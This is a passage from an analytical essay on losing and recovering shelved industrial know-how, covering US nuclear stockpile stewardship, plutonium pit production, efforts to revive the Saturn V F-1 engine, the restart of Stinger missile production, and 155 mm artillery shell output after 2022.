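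The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains existing warheads using computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear test. The program was also meant to preserve designers' skills. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, divides their history into charismatic, routine and "virtual" periods. In the virtual period, designers had to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been sitting in filing cabinets, and to convert old two-dimensional simulation programs into three-dimensional ones for new computers.

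People who do such work learn a great deal about weapons, possibly including things that the first designers never understood. But the older training was different in kind. A designer once told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty was tested, and that he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their proposals. A design that was tested could fail in front of everyone. A designer's prediction can also fail in a simulation, but only under rules that other designers have put into it.

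Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke see stewardship as a kind of repair. As Ritchie summarises their work, the United States repaired the arguments that justified its weapons complex, the laboratories' equipment, and the institutions that produce knowledge about weapons. In this view, knowledge lasts only as long as people maintain and revise it, and it changes in the process. MacKenzie and Spinardi paid more attention to the knowledge lost as people retire. If Sims and Henke are right, the country could lose the old judgement and still have competent designers, who would know different things.

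Without testing, it would be harder to tell whether weapon designers were competent. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that designers could argue about why a test had failed, but seldom about whether it had. Without tests, they can also argue about whether a design would fail at all. In 1993, when Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future, one of them warned that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

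### The shelved ability to test

Testing is a clearer case of shelving than design, because the government stopped testing but ordered that it remain possible to resume. In 1993 President Clinton required the Energy Department to be able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so. According to Ritchie, the laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, which ran training exercises and maintained a list of retirees with testing experience. Officials assessed readiness every year.

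In 2021 a report by the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University found that the country would have trouble carrying out a test in the time allowed. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment and facilities had fallen into disuse. The report cited John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who believed that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force counted 15 specialities that an underground test requires, so one missing team might hold up all the others.

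Some of the difficulty lies in equipment and rules. In 2017 the Energy Department estimated that it could carry out a simple test in 6 to 10 months, given waivers and simplified procedures, compared with 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one. The simple test would also involve less work, so the waivers explain only part of the difference. Still, few shelved capabilities will ever have the support of a presidential order, a permanent staff and regular exercises. Even with that support, the staff spent almost thirty years rehearsing parts of the job without anyone doing all of it.

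Ritchie uses this experience to argue that a disarmed country could not easily remain permanently ready to rearm. He treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a wider process, in which a country also loses materials, institutions and the shared belief that the weapons are worth having. He borrows Koretsky's distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, nobody makes or uses the technology, but everything needed for it remains, so reversing the decision can be simple. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the people have left or forgotten what they knew, and the technology is very hard to rebuild. An organisation that shelves a capability is counting on weak decline. American nuclear testing seems to have drifted from weak towards strong decline while the government was trying to prevent it.

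Ritchie does not think that disarmament can be made absolutely irreversible. He thinks a state determined to rearm whatever the time, difficulty and cost would probably succeed, so he writes of degrees of irreversibility. Supporters of disarmament and supporters of testing both describe this knowledge as fragile, and both have reasons to exaggerate how easily the skills disappear. Supporters of disarmament want to show that it could last, while supporters of testing want to show that the country cannot do without tests.

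### Plutonium pits

Production offers a check that depends less on opinion, because a plant either makes acceptable parts or does not. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado had made most of the present American pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, by 1989, according to *Don't Pull the Trigger*, a 2026 Common Dreams article that campaigns against making new ones. Production ended there amid safety and environmental problems across the weapons complex, not because anyone had forgotten how to make pits. Los Alamos resumed certified production on a small scale in 2007, with pits for the W88 warhead, but did not sustain it.

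In October 2024 NNSA completed the first stockpile-quality pit for a newer warhead, the W87-1. Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives* reports that later pits have been modeled on it, and that the director of Los Alamos, Thom Mason, said in January 2026 that the laboratory had exceeded all its production objectives. He would not say how many pits it had made, but the number is probably small, because in April the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. The goal was 100 pits during the Trump administration, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary*.

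The official requirement is a much larger capacity of 80 pits a year by 2030, with 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. NNSA's deputy head, Scott Pappano, remains committed to using both sites, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA No. 2 Committed To A “Two-Site Solution” For Pits*. But the Energy Department approved full construction of the main building at Savannah River only in October 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*, so 2030 looks out of reach there. The approval also set a baseline for the building's cost and schedule. Six months earlier, a member of Congress was still asking when NNSA would provide a complete life-cycle cost estimate.

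Construction, regulation and a long period of low demand seem to account for most of the delay, though the dates allow only a rough division. Ritchie notes that officials in the 1990s estimated it would take at least 12 years to move Rocky Flats' work elsewhere. Many people from the plant would still have been available then, so that time can hardly have been for recovering forgotten skills. For much of the 35 years between 1989 and 2024, the government was not trying to make pits in quantity. The first W87-1 pit came about ten years after Congress set the requirement in 2014. The Savannah River plant still has no finished building, so gaps in its future workers' knowledge of pit making cannot be what is delaying it.

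Workers' skill may matter more once the building is ready. NNSA is building a separate training centre at Savannah River where they can practise beforehand without nuclear material. The first operations equipment had arrived by September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility*. NNSA also planned time for learning with Fogbank, but late construction took up half of it. The agency now has fewer people to prevent this from happening again. Its federal staff fell by nearly 12 per cent between late 2024 and early 2026, to 1,755, while its workload was the heaviest since the Cold War, according to GAO figures in Defense Daily's *GAO*. These staff mostly supervise contractors and do not make pits.

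Old stock makes the delay less serious, as it did with the B61's plastic. A Common Dreams article arguing that new pits are unnecessary counts more than 15,000 pits in reserve at Pantex. It cites a 2006 study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the government, for the claim that pits last at least 100 years. It also says that NNSA has refused to release the results of a 2025 JASON study.

The W87-1 pit does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose argument requires a complete break of perhaps two generations. Los Alamos kept working with plutonium after Rocky Flats stopped, and it completed a small production run about halfway through the gap. MacKenzie and Spinardi would probably ask how anyone knows the new pits are equivalent to the old ones. Inspectors can compare each pit with the approved model, but that model was approved on the basis of calculations, non-nuclear experiments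 and the judgement of designers, few of whom can have taken part in a nuclear test.

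## The Saturn V's F-1 engine: what the surviving documents left out

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Each engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, delivered 98 production engines to NASA, and 65 flew on 13 rockets between 1967 and 1973 without a failure. NASA has since considered reviving the engine more than once. In 2013 its engineers fired one component of an old F-1, but nobody has built a new F-1.

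A team reviving the F-1 would have one great advantage over the people who refurbish warheads, because it could fire the finished engine on a test stand to see whether it worked.

### Did NASA lose the plans?

Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General said the Saturn V's blueprints were on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, denying a popular story that NASA had lost or destroyed them. He said the federal archives in East Point, Georgia, had another 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents, and Rocketdyne had dozens of volumes of its own. Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017) traces his statement to a Space.com report of March 2000.

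The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* calls the popular story partially true. Its account deserves more weight than a general assurance because it rests on a search of archives in Georgia, at Marshall and at several other sites, which turned up hundreds of thousands of pages with considerable gaps. No complete set of technical documents had ever existed. Contractors produced much of the material and kept it at their own plants, and when their contracts ended they had no duty to preserve it unless the contract required them to. The companies that built the first and second stages did not share their documents with each other.

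In 1991 NASA listed the Saturn records then in storage in Atlanta and proposed what to do with them. NASA's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* marks the specifications, drawings and design reviews as permanent, and marks a second group for destruction in January 1997, including component logbooks, inspection logs, quality-assurance files and 21 cubic feet of Rocketdyne engine reports. NASA meant to keep the files that described the intended design and to destroy many of those that recorded what workers had actually built.

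The form does not prove that anyone carried out the destruction. But the second group makes up about nine-tenths of the list by volume. The whole list totals roughly 2,900 cubic feet, the figure Shawcross gave nine years later, so he may have been counting files that no longer existed.

Some manufacturing papers survived elsewhere. The University of Alabama in Huntsville, for instance, holds *Furnace Brazing the F-1 Thrust Chamber for Apollo* (1965), a report on joining metal parts with a molten filler.

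### What the drawings could not tell

The F-1's designers worked under intense time pressure and without computer-aided design. They drew a part, had it made, then tested and changed it until it was good enough. Workers then built each engine largely by hand, so no two were quite alike, and the drawings did not record all the differences.

Welding is the clearest example. An F-1 had thousands of welds, and Nick Case, a Marshall engineer who later helped take one of the engines apart, estimated that a single weld could take a day. A drawing can specify where a weld goes and which metals it joins, but a new welder can't learn from it the steady hand needed to make joints like the ones Case's team admired.

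Building the injector, a metal plate more than a metre across that sprayed fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber, required judging which flaws were harmless. Workers drilled its holes by hand. On one plate, the Marshall engineers could see that a worker had started a hole in the wrong place, stopped, and drilled it in the right one. Rocketdyne had kept the plate. The drawing shows where the hole belongs, but not that a false start beside it is harmless. Erin Betts, another of the engineers, said her team wanted to learn which imperfections were acceptable, since a manufacturer today might throw such a part away. The warhead designers had to make the same kind of judgement about nicks and scratches.

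The original engineers did not fully understand one important part of their own design. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant began to swirl and set off violent oscillations. Engineers solved this by attaching short barriers, called baffles, to the face of the injector. They found the arrangement by trial and error, and nobody knew whether it was the best one. As with Fogbank's impurity, even a full set of interviews could not have supplied the missing explanation. But Rocketdyne knew that the baffles mattered and put them in the drawings, so a faithful copy of the engine would have included them. The missing explanation would matter only to a team that wanted to change the design.

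All this makes it plausible that the documents alone would not have been enough to build an F-1. That remains a judgement by engineers who have studied the hardware, because nobody has tested it.

### Rocketdyne's taped interviews

Rocketdyne had foreseen part of the problem. Its F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program, which Shawcross dated to the late 1960s, produced twenty volumes on subjects such as the injector's rings, the valves, engine assembly and electrical cables. The Space Review reports that the company also recorded interviews with the people who designed and manufactured the engine, asking which parts had been difficult to make and what tricks they had learned from building one engine after another.

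The company asked good questions, and it asked them while many of the workers were presumably still easy to find. Such questions suit relational knowledge but would have been less useful for passing on the welders' skill, which people have to practise even after hearing it explained.

No one knows whether the interviews would have worked. The main accounts of later revival efforts describe engineers using drawings, old engines and the advice of retired staff, but do not mention anyone using the twenty volumes. Rocketdyne did much of what an organisation should do before shelving a capability, but it did not run a rebuild test, which would have shown what the volumes lacked.

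At a 2006 seminar, Robert Biggs, who had worked on the F-1, and other engineers described how they had developed Apollo's engines. NASA published an edited transcript in 2023 as *On the Shoulders of Giants*. Development engineers would not necessarily have known, however, what the people on the shop floor had done.

### People and suppliers, but no buyer

The best opportunity to restart production came about twenty years after the last flight. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, NASA was planning to return to the Moon under its Space Exploration Initiative and considered the F-1A, a more powerful version that Rocketdyne had demonstrated on two engines during the Apollo period.

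In 1992 Rocketdyne counted 248 people with F-1 experience who were still working and 76 who had retired but were available. It estimated that restarting the line would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. The estimate apparently excluded the special test stands. A conference paper that March, by B. W. Shelton of Marshall and T. Murphy of Rocketdyne, estimated about $500 million for the production line and test facilities together. The paper also reported that suppliers existed for all major parts, according to a summary by the space writer David Portree that Gary (2003) quotes in a mailing-list message.

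Rocketdyne put the original development of the F-1 at $1.77 billion in the same dollars, so a restart would have cost between a sixth and a third as much. The company stood to win the work, which gave it a reason to be optimistic, but it had already restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines in 1989 after a 21-year break.

Nobody found out whether the estimates were right, because the Space Exploration Initiative ended and NASA had no use for the engine. The obstacle for Rocketdyne in 1992 was the lack of a customer, not lost skill. Many experienced people were still there, and so were the suppliers. The contractors had scrapped the Saturn V's tooling long before, but the restart budget was supposed to cover new tools.

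By 2000 Shawcross thought there was no point in even contemplating a new Saturn V. The Ask MetaFilter thread *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* quotes his reason: "the hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more". This need not contradict Shelton and Murphy, who wrote eight years earlier and only about the engine. A manufacturer might find suppliers for an engine's major parts but have no hope of finding them for every switch and connector in the whole rocket.

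### Taking the engines apart

NASA returned to the F-1 when it was considering kerosene-burning boosters for the Space Launch System (SLS), a rocket meant to match the Saturn V in size. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) explains that NASA's younger engineers knew mostly hydrogen engines, such as the Space Shuttle's. A small team at Marshall therefore collected the F-1's drawings and data packages and asked to take an engine apart.

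The team chose engine F-6090, which Rocketdyne had assembled in December 1968. It had run for 240 seconds on a test stand and been installed on the rocket meant for Apollo 19. NASA cancelled that mission, and the engine had since been in storage for decades. Rainwater had done some damage, but the engine was otherwise in excellent condition.

Before opening it, the team scanned the outside with structured light. A projector casts stripes onto a surface, two cameras record how they fall, and software turns the images into a three-dimensional model. Each scan covers only a small area, so the engineers stuck hundreds of dots on the metal to help the software join the scans together. Gradl and Black presented the method at a conference in August 2012, in *Resurrecting the F-1*.

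The team then could not open the engine without special tools, which had disappeared long ago. One bolt in the turbopump, the machine that forces propellant into the engine, needed its own adapter. The team designed one from the scan and printed it from metal powder in less than half a day. In the 1960s a toolmaker would have needed a drawing of the bolt or the bolt itself. The team again worked from the actual part, which was more dependable than any drawing because it included any changes the workers had made.

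With tools like this, the engineers took F-6090 apart, scanned the pieces and assembled the scans into a computer model. The model showed the clearances between parts as well as the shape of each part. The scanner also picked up soot on the turbine blades from the firing in the 1960s, which was useful to people who had little experience of how kerosene engines foul.

The team took parts for testing from a second engine, F-6049. According to the Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*, Rocketdyne had built it for Apollo 11, but NASA withdrew it after a problem in a test in Mississippi, and it ended up at the Smithsonian. The team removed its gas generator and had to replace every seal and gasket because the old ones had hardened or rotted. Plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that finding working substitutes took a good deal of chemistry. This difficulty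 came more from obsolete materials than from forgotten skill, since a Rocketdyne technician from 1968 would have faced it too.

### What the 2013 firings tested

On 10 January 2013 the team fired the refurbished gas generator for 20 seconds on a Marshall test stand. This component burns a little of the engine's propellant to make hot gas, which spins the turbine that drives the pumps. It produced about 31,000 pounds of thrust, roughly 2 per cent of a complete F-1's. The team could not fire a whole engine at Marshall because NASA had converted the old test facilities to other uses, and Huntsville had grown so much that the noise would probably have broken windows across the city.

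NASA's *Saturn V F-1 Gas Generator Hot-fire Test* lists two main aims, to measure the performance of the refurbished generator and to show that the modified stand could handle kerosene and liquid oxygen. Modern instruments also collected data that nobody had gathered in the 1960s. The team fired the generator 11 times in this first series.

Dynetics, a Huntsville engineering company, then ran a second series with Rocketdyne in February and March. *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* (Crocker, 2017) reports ten tests totalling 235 seconds of firing. The generator burned stably at every power level from 63 to 100 per cent, and its performance was consistent with the old data.

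These firings show that forty-year-old parts still worked with new seals, and that new engineers could learn to run them with some advice from Rocketdyne veterans. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could still make the parts. The young engineers gained experience of kerosene engines by taking apart and operating an F-1, but nobody on the team had to weld a thrust chamber.

### The F-1B

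Dynetics and Rocketdyne wanted to build a new version of the engine, the F-1B, for boosters on either side of the SLS. In October 2012, NASA gave the Dynetics team a 30-month, $73.3 million contract that covered work on the booster's tanks as well as the engine. R. H. Coates, a senior engineer on the Marshall team, told the Star-Advertiser that a modern version "wouldn't be your daddy's F-1".

The plan was to keep the basic way the engine worked and remove as much handwork as possible. Day (*A mighty thunderous silence*) and Crocker describe the main changes.

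| Part | Original F-1 | F-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Combustion chamber and nozzle | About 5,600 manufactured parts, with walls built up from tubes | About 40 parts, with cooling channels in solid walls |
| Turbine exhaust | A large manifold curving around the nozzle and venting into it | A simpler duct down the side |
| Gas generator injector | Machined and joined by conventional methods | A core printed by laser from metal powder, with a manifold welded on |
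| Start-up | Each step mechanically or otherwise triggered the next, like clockwork | Mostly computer control |

Rocketdyne made the new injector and fired it in September 2015, on the same stand as the original and with an original valve and combustor. The results closely matched those from 2013. Space Foundation's *Dynetics and Aerojet Rocketdyne Team Performs Successful Gas Generator Test* (2015) reports the company's claim that printing halved the cost of the part and cut delivery from months to weeks. The cost saving is a manufacturer's claim in a press release, but the matching results are good evidence that Rocketdyne recovered the part's function, which it did without recovering the skills of the machinists who used to make it.

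The team made less progress on the rest of the engine. It cast a new pump housing and turbine blades and took apart an old turbopump. NASA's budget for the programme then tightened, and the agency cut the next big test, which would have run the gas generator and turbopump together. When work stopped, the designers had drawn all the major parts of the new combustion chamber but had made none of them. Dynetics' contract had meanwhile expanded to include research into a different type of kerosene engine, which might also replace the Russian engines on the Atlas V.

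The F-1B ended for much the same reason as the F-1A. It would have given the SLS a capacity of 150 tonnes, 20 more than NASA required, and NASA did not want to pay for the extra capacity. Veterans from the 1960s could not have changed that. NASA had now shelved the engine a second time. It had better computer models than before, but nobody had built the new design.

### When is redesign cheaper than reproduction?

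Redesign is attractive when new methods remove the steps that needed the lost skill. If a machine can make a chamber wall in a few pieces, a manufacturer no longer has to train people to join thousands of small ones. Redesign also makes sense when the old parts are unavailable, as with the Stinger missile's electronics. An exact copy can also be impossible. Shelton and Murphy wanted to replace the F-1's asbestos, for example, so even their restarted engine would have differed from the original.

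A redesign also needs a convincing test. Rocketdyne could fire the printed injector and compare the results with records of the original's performance, but NNSA could not use a nuclear test to check its alternative to Fogbank. Without such a comparison, a faithful copy may be worth spending heavily on, because departing from the old process adds risks that nobody can measure.

It is easy to underestimate what it takes to prove a new design. Crocker presents the F-1B as a way to keep the benefits of Apollo's experience, which seems fair for the gas generator. But 65 successful engines are weaker evidence for a combustion chamber built in a new way, and combustion had caused the original F-1's most dangerous problems. The team never fired the new chamber, so the largest planned simplification remained untested.

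The number of engines ordered also matters. Rocketdyne's 1992 price of $15 million each assumed an order of at least 40. The $315 million restart would have added about $8 million to the cost of each engine in an order of 40, and more than $31 million in an order of ten. A redesign has its own fixed costs for design and testing, which it recovers only if it saves enough on each engine. The F-1B never got far enough for anyone to check this for a whole engine.

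Old hardware can make either route cheaper, and sometimes it can be put back into service. For the SLS, NASA used engines left over from the Space Shuttle, which *Next-Generation RS-25 Engines for the NASA Space Launch System* (2017) describes as "effectively free flight-certified hardware". If an engine is too old to fly, engineers can still use its valves in a test, measure its parts in case the drawings are wrong, and compare the performance of new parts against it.

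The surviving engines are a less reliable guide to quality. Rocketdyne had accepted most of the engines now in storage and museums, so they show some of the flaws that its inspectors tolerated. The misdrilled injector shows that one mistake was harmless, but not how much further off the hole could have been before an inspector rejected the plate. To learn that, the Marshall engineers would have needed some of the parts Rocketdyne threw away, with a record of why each was rejected.

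## Stinger missiles and artillery shells: raising output after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 suddenly raised demand for Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and 155 mm artillery shells, the standard size for NATO howitzers. The United States had bought no Stingers for its own forces for about 18 years, but it had kept making the shells at a low rate. Shell output doubled by 2023, whereas the Army expected to wait until 2026 for the Stingers it ordered in May 2022.

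The Stinger is partly an example of lost know-how. Raytheon, its manufacturer, brought back retired staff to teach new ones, but it also had to redesign electronics because nobody sold the old parts anymore. Artillery shell production stalled in 2024 at well under half the Army's goal, mostly for lack of working machinery. There is little sign that anyone had forgotten how to make shells.

### The Stinger line in 2022

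The Stinger is a heat-seeking missile that a soldier can carry and fire at low-flying aircraft. The Army first fielded it in 1981. According to Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, American purchases stopped because stocks were full, a life-extension programme kept the old missiles usable, and the Army was pursuing a modern replacement. The United States then sent Ukraine more than 1,400 Stingers in about two months, and eventually over 3,000.

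In June 2023 Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, said that the Stinger had "been out of production for 20 years". This was true only of missiles for American forces. Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine* reported in April 2022 that Raytheon still had the missile in "limited production" for one foreign customer. MilitaryLeak (2021) reports a July 2021 Army contract for Stinger production worth $320.7 million, presumably for foreign buyers, since the Army was buying none for itself. Aerojet Rocketdyne, the successor to the company that built the F-1, had also been making Stinger motors for decades, for foreign sales and the life-extension programme, according to its parent company, L3Harris (2024).

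According to Loidolt, Raytheon had started and stopped the Stinger line seven times to fill foreign orders, so it had far more practice at restarting than Y-12 had with Fogbank. But these were small runs, and the foreign customer supplied many of the rare old components itself. Raytheon could fill such orders without solving the shortage of parts, so they were little evidence of whether it could fill a large American one.

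### Parts that nobody made any longer

On 26 April 2022 Greg Hayes, the chief executive of Raytheon's parent company, told financial analysts that some Stinger components were no longer on the market and that the company would have to redesign electronics in the missile and its seeker head, the part in the nose that finds and follows the target's heat. Selinger's *Increasing Stinger missile production will take time, Raytheon CEO says* adds that Raytheon had only a "very limited" stock of material for more missiles.

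Loidolt says microelectronics often cause this kind of delay. Weapons makers have turned to ordinary commercial chips, which manufacturers stop selling long before the weapons that contain them leave service. A missile maker can make a lifetime buy, purchasing all the chips it will ever need while the supplier still makes them, but this is expensive and useless for parts that deteriorate in storage. Or it can design a replacement and prove that it works, which takes time and money.

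A company with regular orders can replace parts as suppliers discontinue them. If orders stop for 18 years, nobody has much reason to pay for replacements, and the company may have to design several at once when its customer needs deliveries quickly.

Raytheon changed the circuit cards it had to change and kept the handwork, including fitting the nose cone, so it had to do new engineering and relearn old manual skills for the same missile. The F-1B's designers had tried to redesign their engine for modern manufacturing, but Kremer rejected this approach for the Stinger because automating production would have meant redesigning the entire seeker and then putting the weapon through a lengthy certification.

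### Retirees in their seventies

Kremer said in Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* that the company was bringing back former employees in their seventies to teach new ones how to build a Stinger from drawings made during the Carter administration (1977–1981). Staff were also fetching test equipment from warehouses and "blowing the spider webs off".

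The best public evidence that tacit knowledge mattered to the Stinger restart is that Raytheon wanted teachers even though it had the drawings and a workforce that built more advanced weapons, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. An unnamed source told Breaking Defense that Stinger production used little automation and that artisans did much of the work by hand. Loidolt reports that most of the people with the skills to assemble the missile had retired.

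The evidence is thin, though. Kremer did not say how many retirees came, which steps they taught, or how long the new staff would have needed without them. He also had an interest in explaining why his company's product was late. Some retirees may have taught unwritten techniques, while others may just have been extra instructors when Raytheon had many people to train.

Raytheon was lucky that demand returned when it did. Teachers in their seventies in 2023 had been in their fifties when the last American orders were placed, so they could have worked on those orders with long experience. Fifteen years later, few of them would have been fit to travel to the factory.

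Because Raytheon had the retirees, the test of giving the job to a veteran can also be applied here. They could not have built the Army's missiles without the missing electronics, so lost skill was not the only obstacle. It is harder to say how much of the delay lost skill caused. Kremer expected it to take about 30 months for Stingers to come off the line, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train employees. Hayes, interviewed the same month, emphasised the redesign of circuit cards and other components, which he said "just takes a long time". The two accounts are compatible if the work went on in parallel, but then removing either cause alone might have saved very little time.

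### Ordered in 2022, due in 2026

The government bought replacements quickly. Congress's extra money reached the Pentagon on 1 May 2022, and the Army awarded Raytheon a contract on 25 May. Inside Defense gives its value as $625 million and its quantity as 1,300 missiles, with production running through June 2026. (Defense One says 1,700, but the lower number comes from Raytheon's own announcement.)

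The contract works out to about $480,000 per missile, but Defense Advancement notes that the price also covered engineering support, test equipment and work on obsolete parts. Nobody has published a breakdown separating the cost of restarting production from the cost of building the missiles.

Early estimates were too optimistic. Loidolt reports that production was originally expected to be able to resume in 2023. When he wrote in December 2025, the Pentagon and Raytheon both expected the first deliveries no earlier than mid-2026. Kremer's figure of 30 months fits this only if he was counting from his interview in June 2023, so that the period ended in late 2025. Counted from the order, it would have ended in November 2024.

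The contract's completion date was 30 June 2026, but there seems to be no public count of the missiles Raytheon had delivered by late 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the date. The Army has continued to place orders. GovCon Wire lists a $126.2 million contract from September 2024 that runs to 2030, and another that runs to September 2031. If those orders hold, Raytheon should not need to recall its retirees again soon.

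### Why some missiles did better

Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other guided weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine. The Army managed all four and quickly obtained money and signed contracts for each.

| Weapon | Orders before the invasion | Production from 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | None from US forces for 18 years | No deliveries from the 2022 order |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | Enough to keep the line minimally active | Up 14 per cent |
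| GMLRS guided rocket | Over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021, including foreign orders | Up 40 per cent |
| PAC-3 MSE interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system | Over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100 per cent |

The Patriot interceptor, the most sophisticated of the four weapons, had the largest increase, so complexity does not explain the differences. Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis explain them, but he concedes that the weapons are not a random sample and not perfectly comparable.

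His comparison does not show whether workers' know-how matters much, because regular orders had preserved much else. Before the war, the maker of the guided rocket had made lifetime buys of the chips for its guidance set and started to develop a second supplier of motors. The managers of the Patriot interceptor had a schedule for redesigning parts before they became obsolete, and an expansion of the factory had begun in 2019.

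The Javelin suggests that a small flow of orders may not be enough to keep a factory ready to raise output. Its production line never shut down, yet the factory's maximum production rate fell after the invasion. The motor supplier struggled to deliver, labour was short, and the company needed more tools and test equipment. Rocket motors also held back Stinger production. Aerojet Rocketdyne had never stopped making them, but knowing how to make the motors did not mean it could make enough.

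### Shell output and its moving target

Production of 155 mm shells had nearly stopped in the mid-2010s. A July 2024 Reuters investigation found that American plants made fewer than 3,000 a month in that period, and that the United States added none to its stockpile between the summer of 2014 and the autumn of 2015. Output had recovered to about 14,000 a month by the eve of the invasion.

Output of 155mm shells then rose quickly. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* puts it at more than 28,000 a month in 2023. Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) reports that the Army reached 40,000 a month in 2024 and was still at that rate in July 2025.

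The Pentagon Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) examined how effectively the department had raised output, and put it at 36,000 shells a month in March 2026. (DoW stands for Department of War, an unofficial name for the Defense Department.) Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* reports that an Army official confirmed that figure in July.

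| Date | Shells a month | What the Army was promising |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 14,000 | |
| 2023 | 28,000 | |
| 2024 | 36,000 in July, 40,000 later | 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of the year, and 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by about the middle of 2026 |
| March to July 2026 | 36,000 | No date for 100,000 |

The fall from 40,000 to 36,000 shells a month may reflect a change in how shells were counted rather than in how many were made. Either way, output in mid-2026 was no higher than Reuters had reported two years earlier. The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026), so money was not the immediate problem. At 36,000 a month, replacing the more than 3 million shells sent to Ukraine would take about seven years, even if nobody fired or sold any in the meantime.

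The Army's forecasts were as poor in 2025 as they had been at the start. Its goal was to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. In June, the official in charge of armaments thought the Army would miss that goal by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). In Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, an Army spokesman explained the delay: "It's hard. Supply chains, raw materials, et cetera."

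### From steel to a finished round

According to Louisville Public Media (2024), Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition programmes, counted output of howitzer rounds in "shots", each consisting of a steel body filled with explosive, a fuze to set it off, a propelling charge to drive it out of the barrel and a primer to light the charge. Different factories make these parts, and a shortage of any one limits the number of complete rounds.

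**Forging and machining.** Workers heat a piece of steel, press it into a hollow body and machine it to exact dimensions. The Inspector General called these bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 rounds a month, as Army Times (2026) reports. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the position of each plant in March 2026:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual bodies a month |
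|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | None |

Scranton was behind because of problems upgrading its equipment. Nobody has given a public reason for Ingersoll's shortfall. The three working plants together made about 46,000 bodies, 10,000 more than the number of finished rounds. The count of rounds may leave out the Canadian bodies, since the two Pennsylvania plants made exactly 36,000. If it doesn't, something later in the process was also holding up production in March.

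**Filling.** Plants in Iowa, Arkansas and Kansas fill the shell bodies with explosive, assemble them and pack them. The Army missed its goal for this step as well, but it expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027. The U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* says the new plant at Camden, Arkansas, should eventually complete 50,000 a month. Task & Purpose notes that the filling plants work faster than the factories that make the shell bodies. The filling plants are limited by the supply of explosive, most of which the United States imports.

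In 2024 a $399 million project to replace an old propellant plant in Virginia was a decade late, and its price had almost doubled. A 2021 Army document listed at least a dozen chemicals for which the United States depended on China and India. But an upgraded factory will more than double one company's output of containers for propelling charges, to 80,000 a month, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency's *Lexington leaders attend grand opening of upgraded munitions facility* (April 2026).

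**Fuzes and primers.** A round is useless without either, but press accounts of the Inspector General's findings do not blame them for the shortfall.

### The factory that made no shells

The plant in Mesquite, Texas, accounts for nearly half the gap between 36,000 and 100,000 shells a month. The Army gave the work to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems in November 2022 and spent $469 million on the plant, which opened in May 2024. By March 2026 the company had not made one shell body that met the contract's specifications.

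The failure resulted from a decision to save time. The Army wanted bodies for its current shell, the M795. Ordering new equipment to make them would have been slow, but equipment for an older shell, the M107, was already available. The M107 dates from 1958 and is slightly shorter and lighter. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the Inspector General's finding that Army officials accepted "an unproven production process" because they expected adapting the available machines to be faster. The officials called the project a high-risk, high-reward opportunity.

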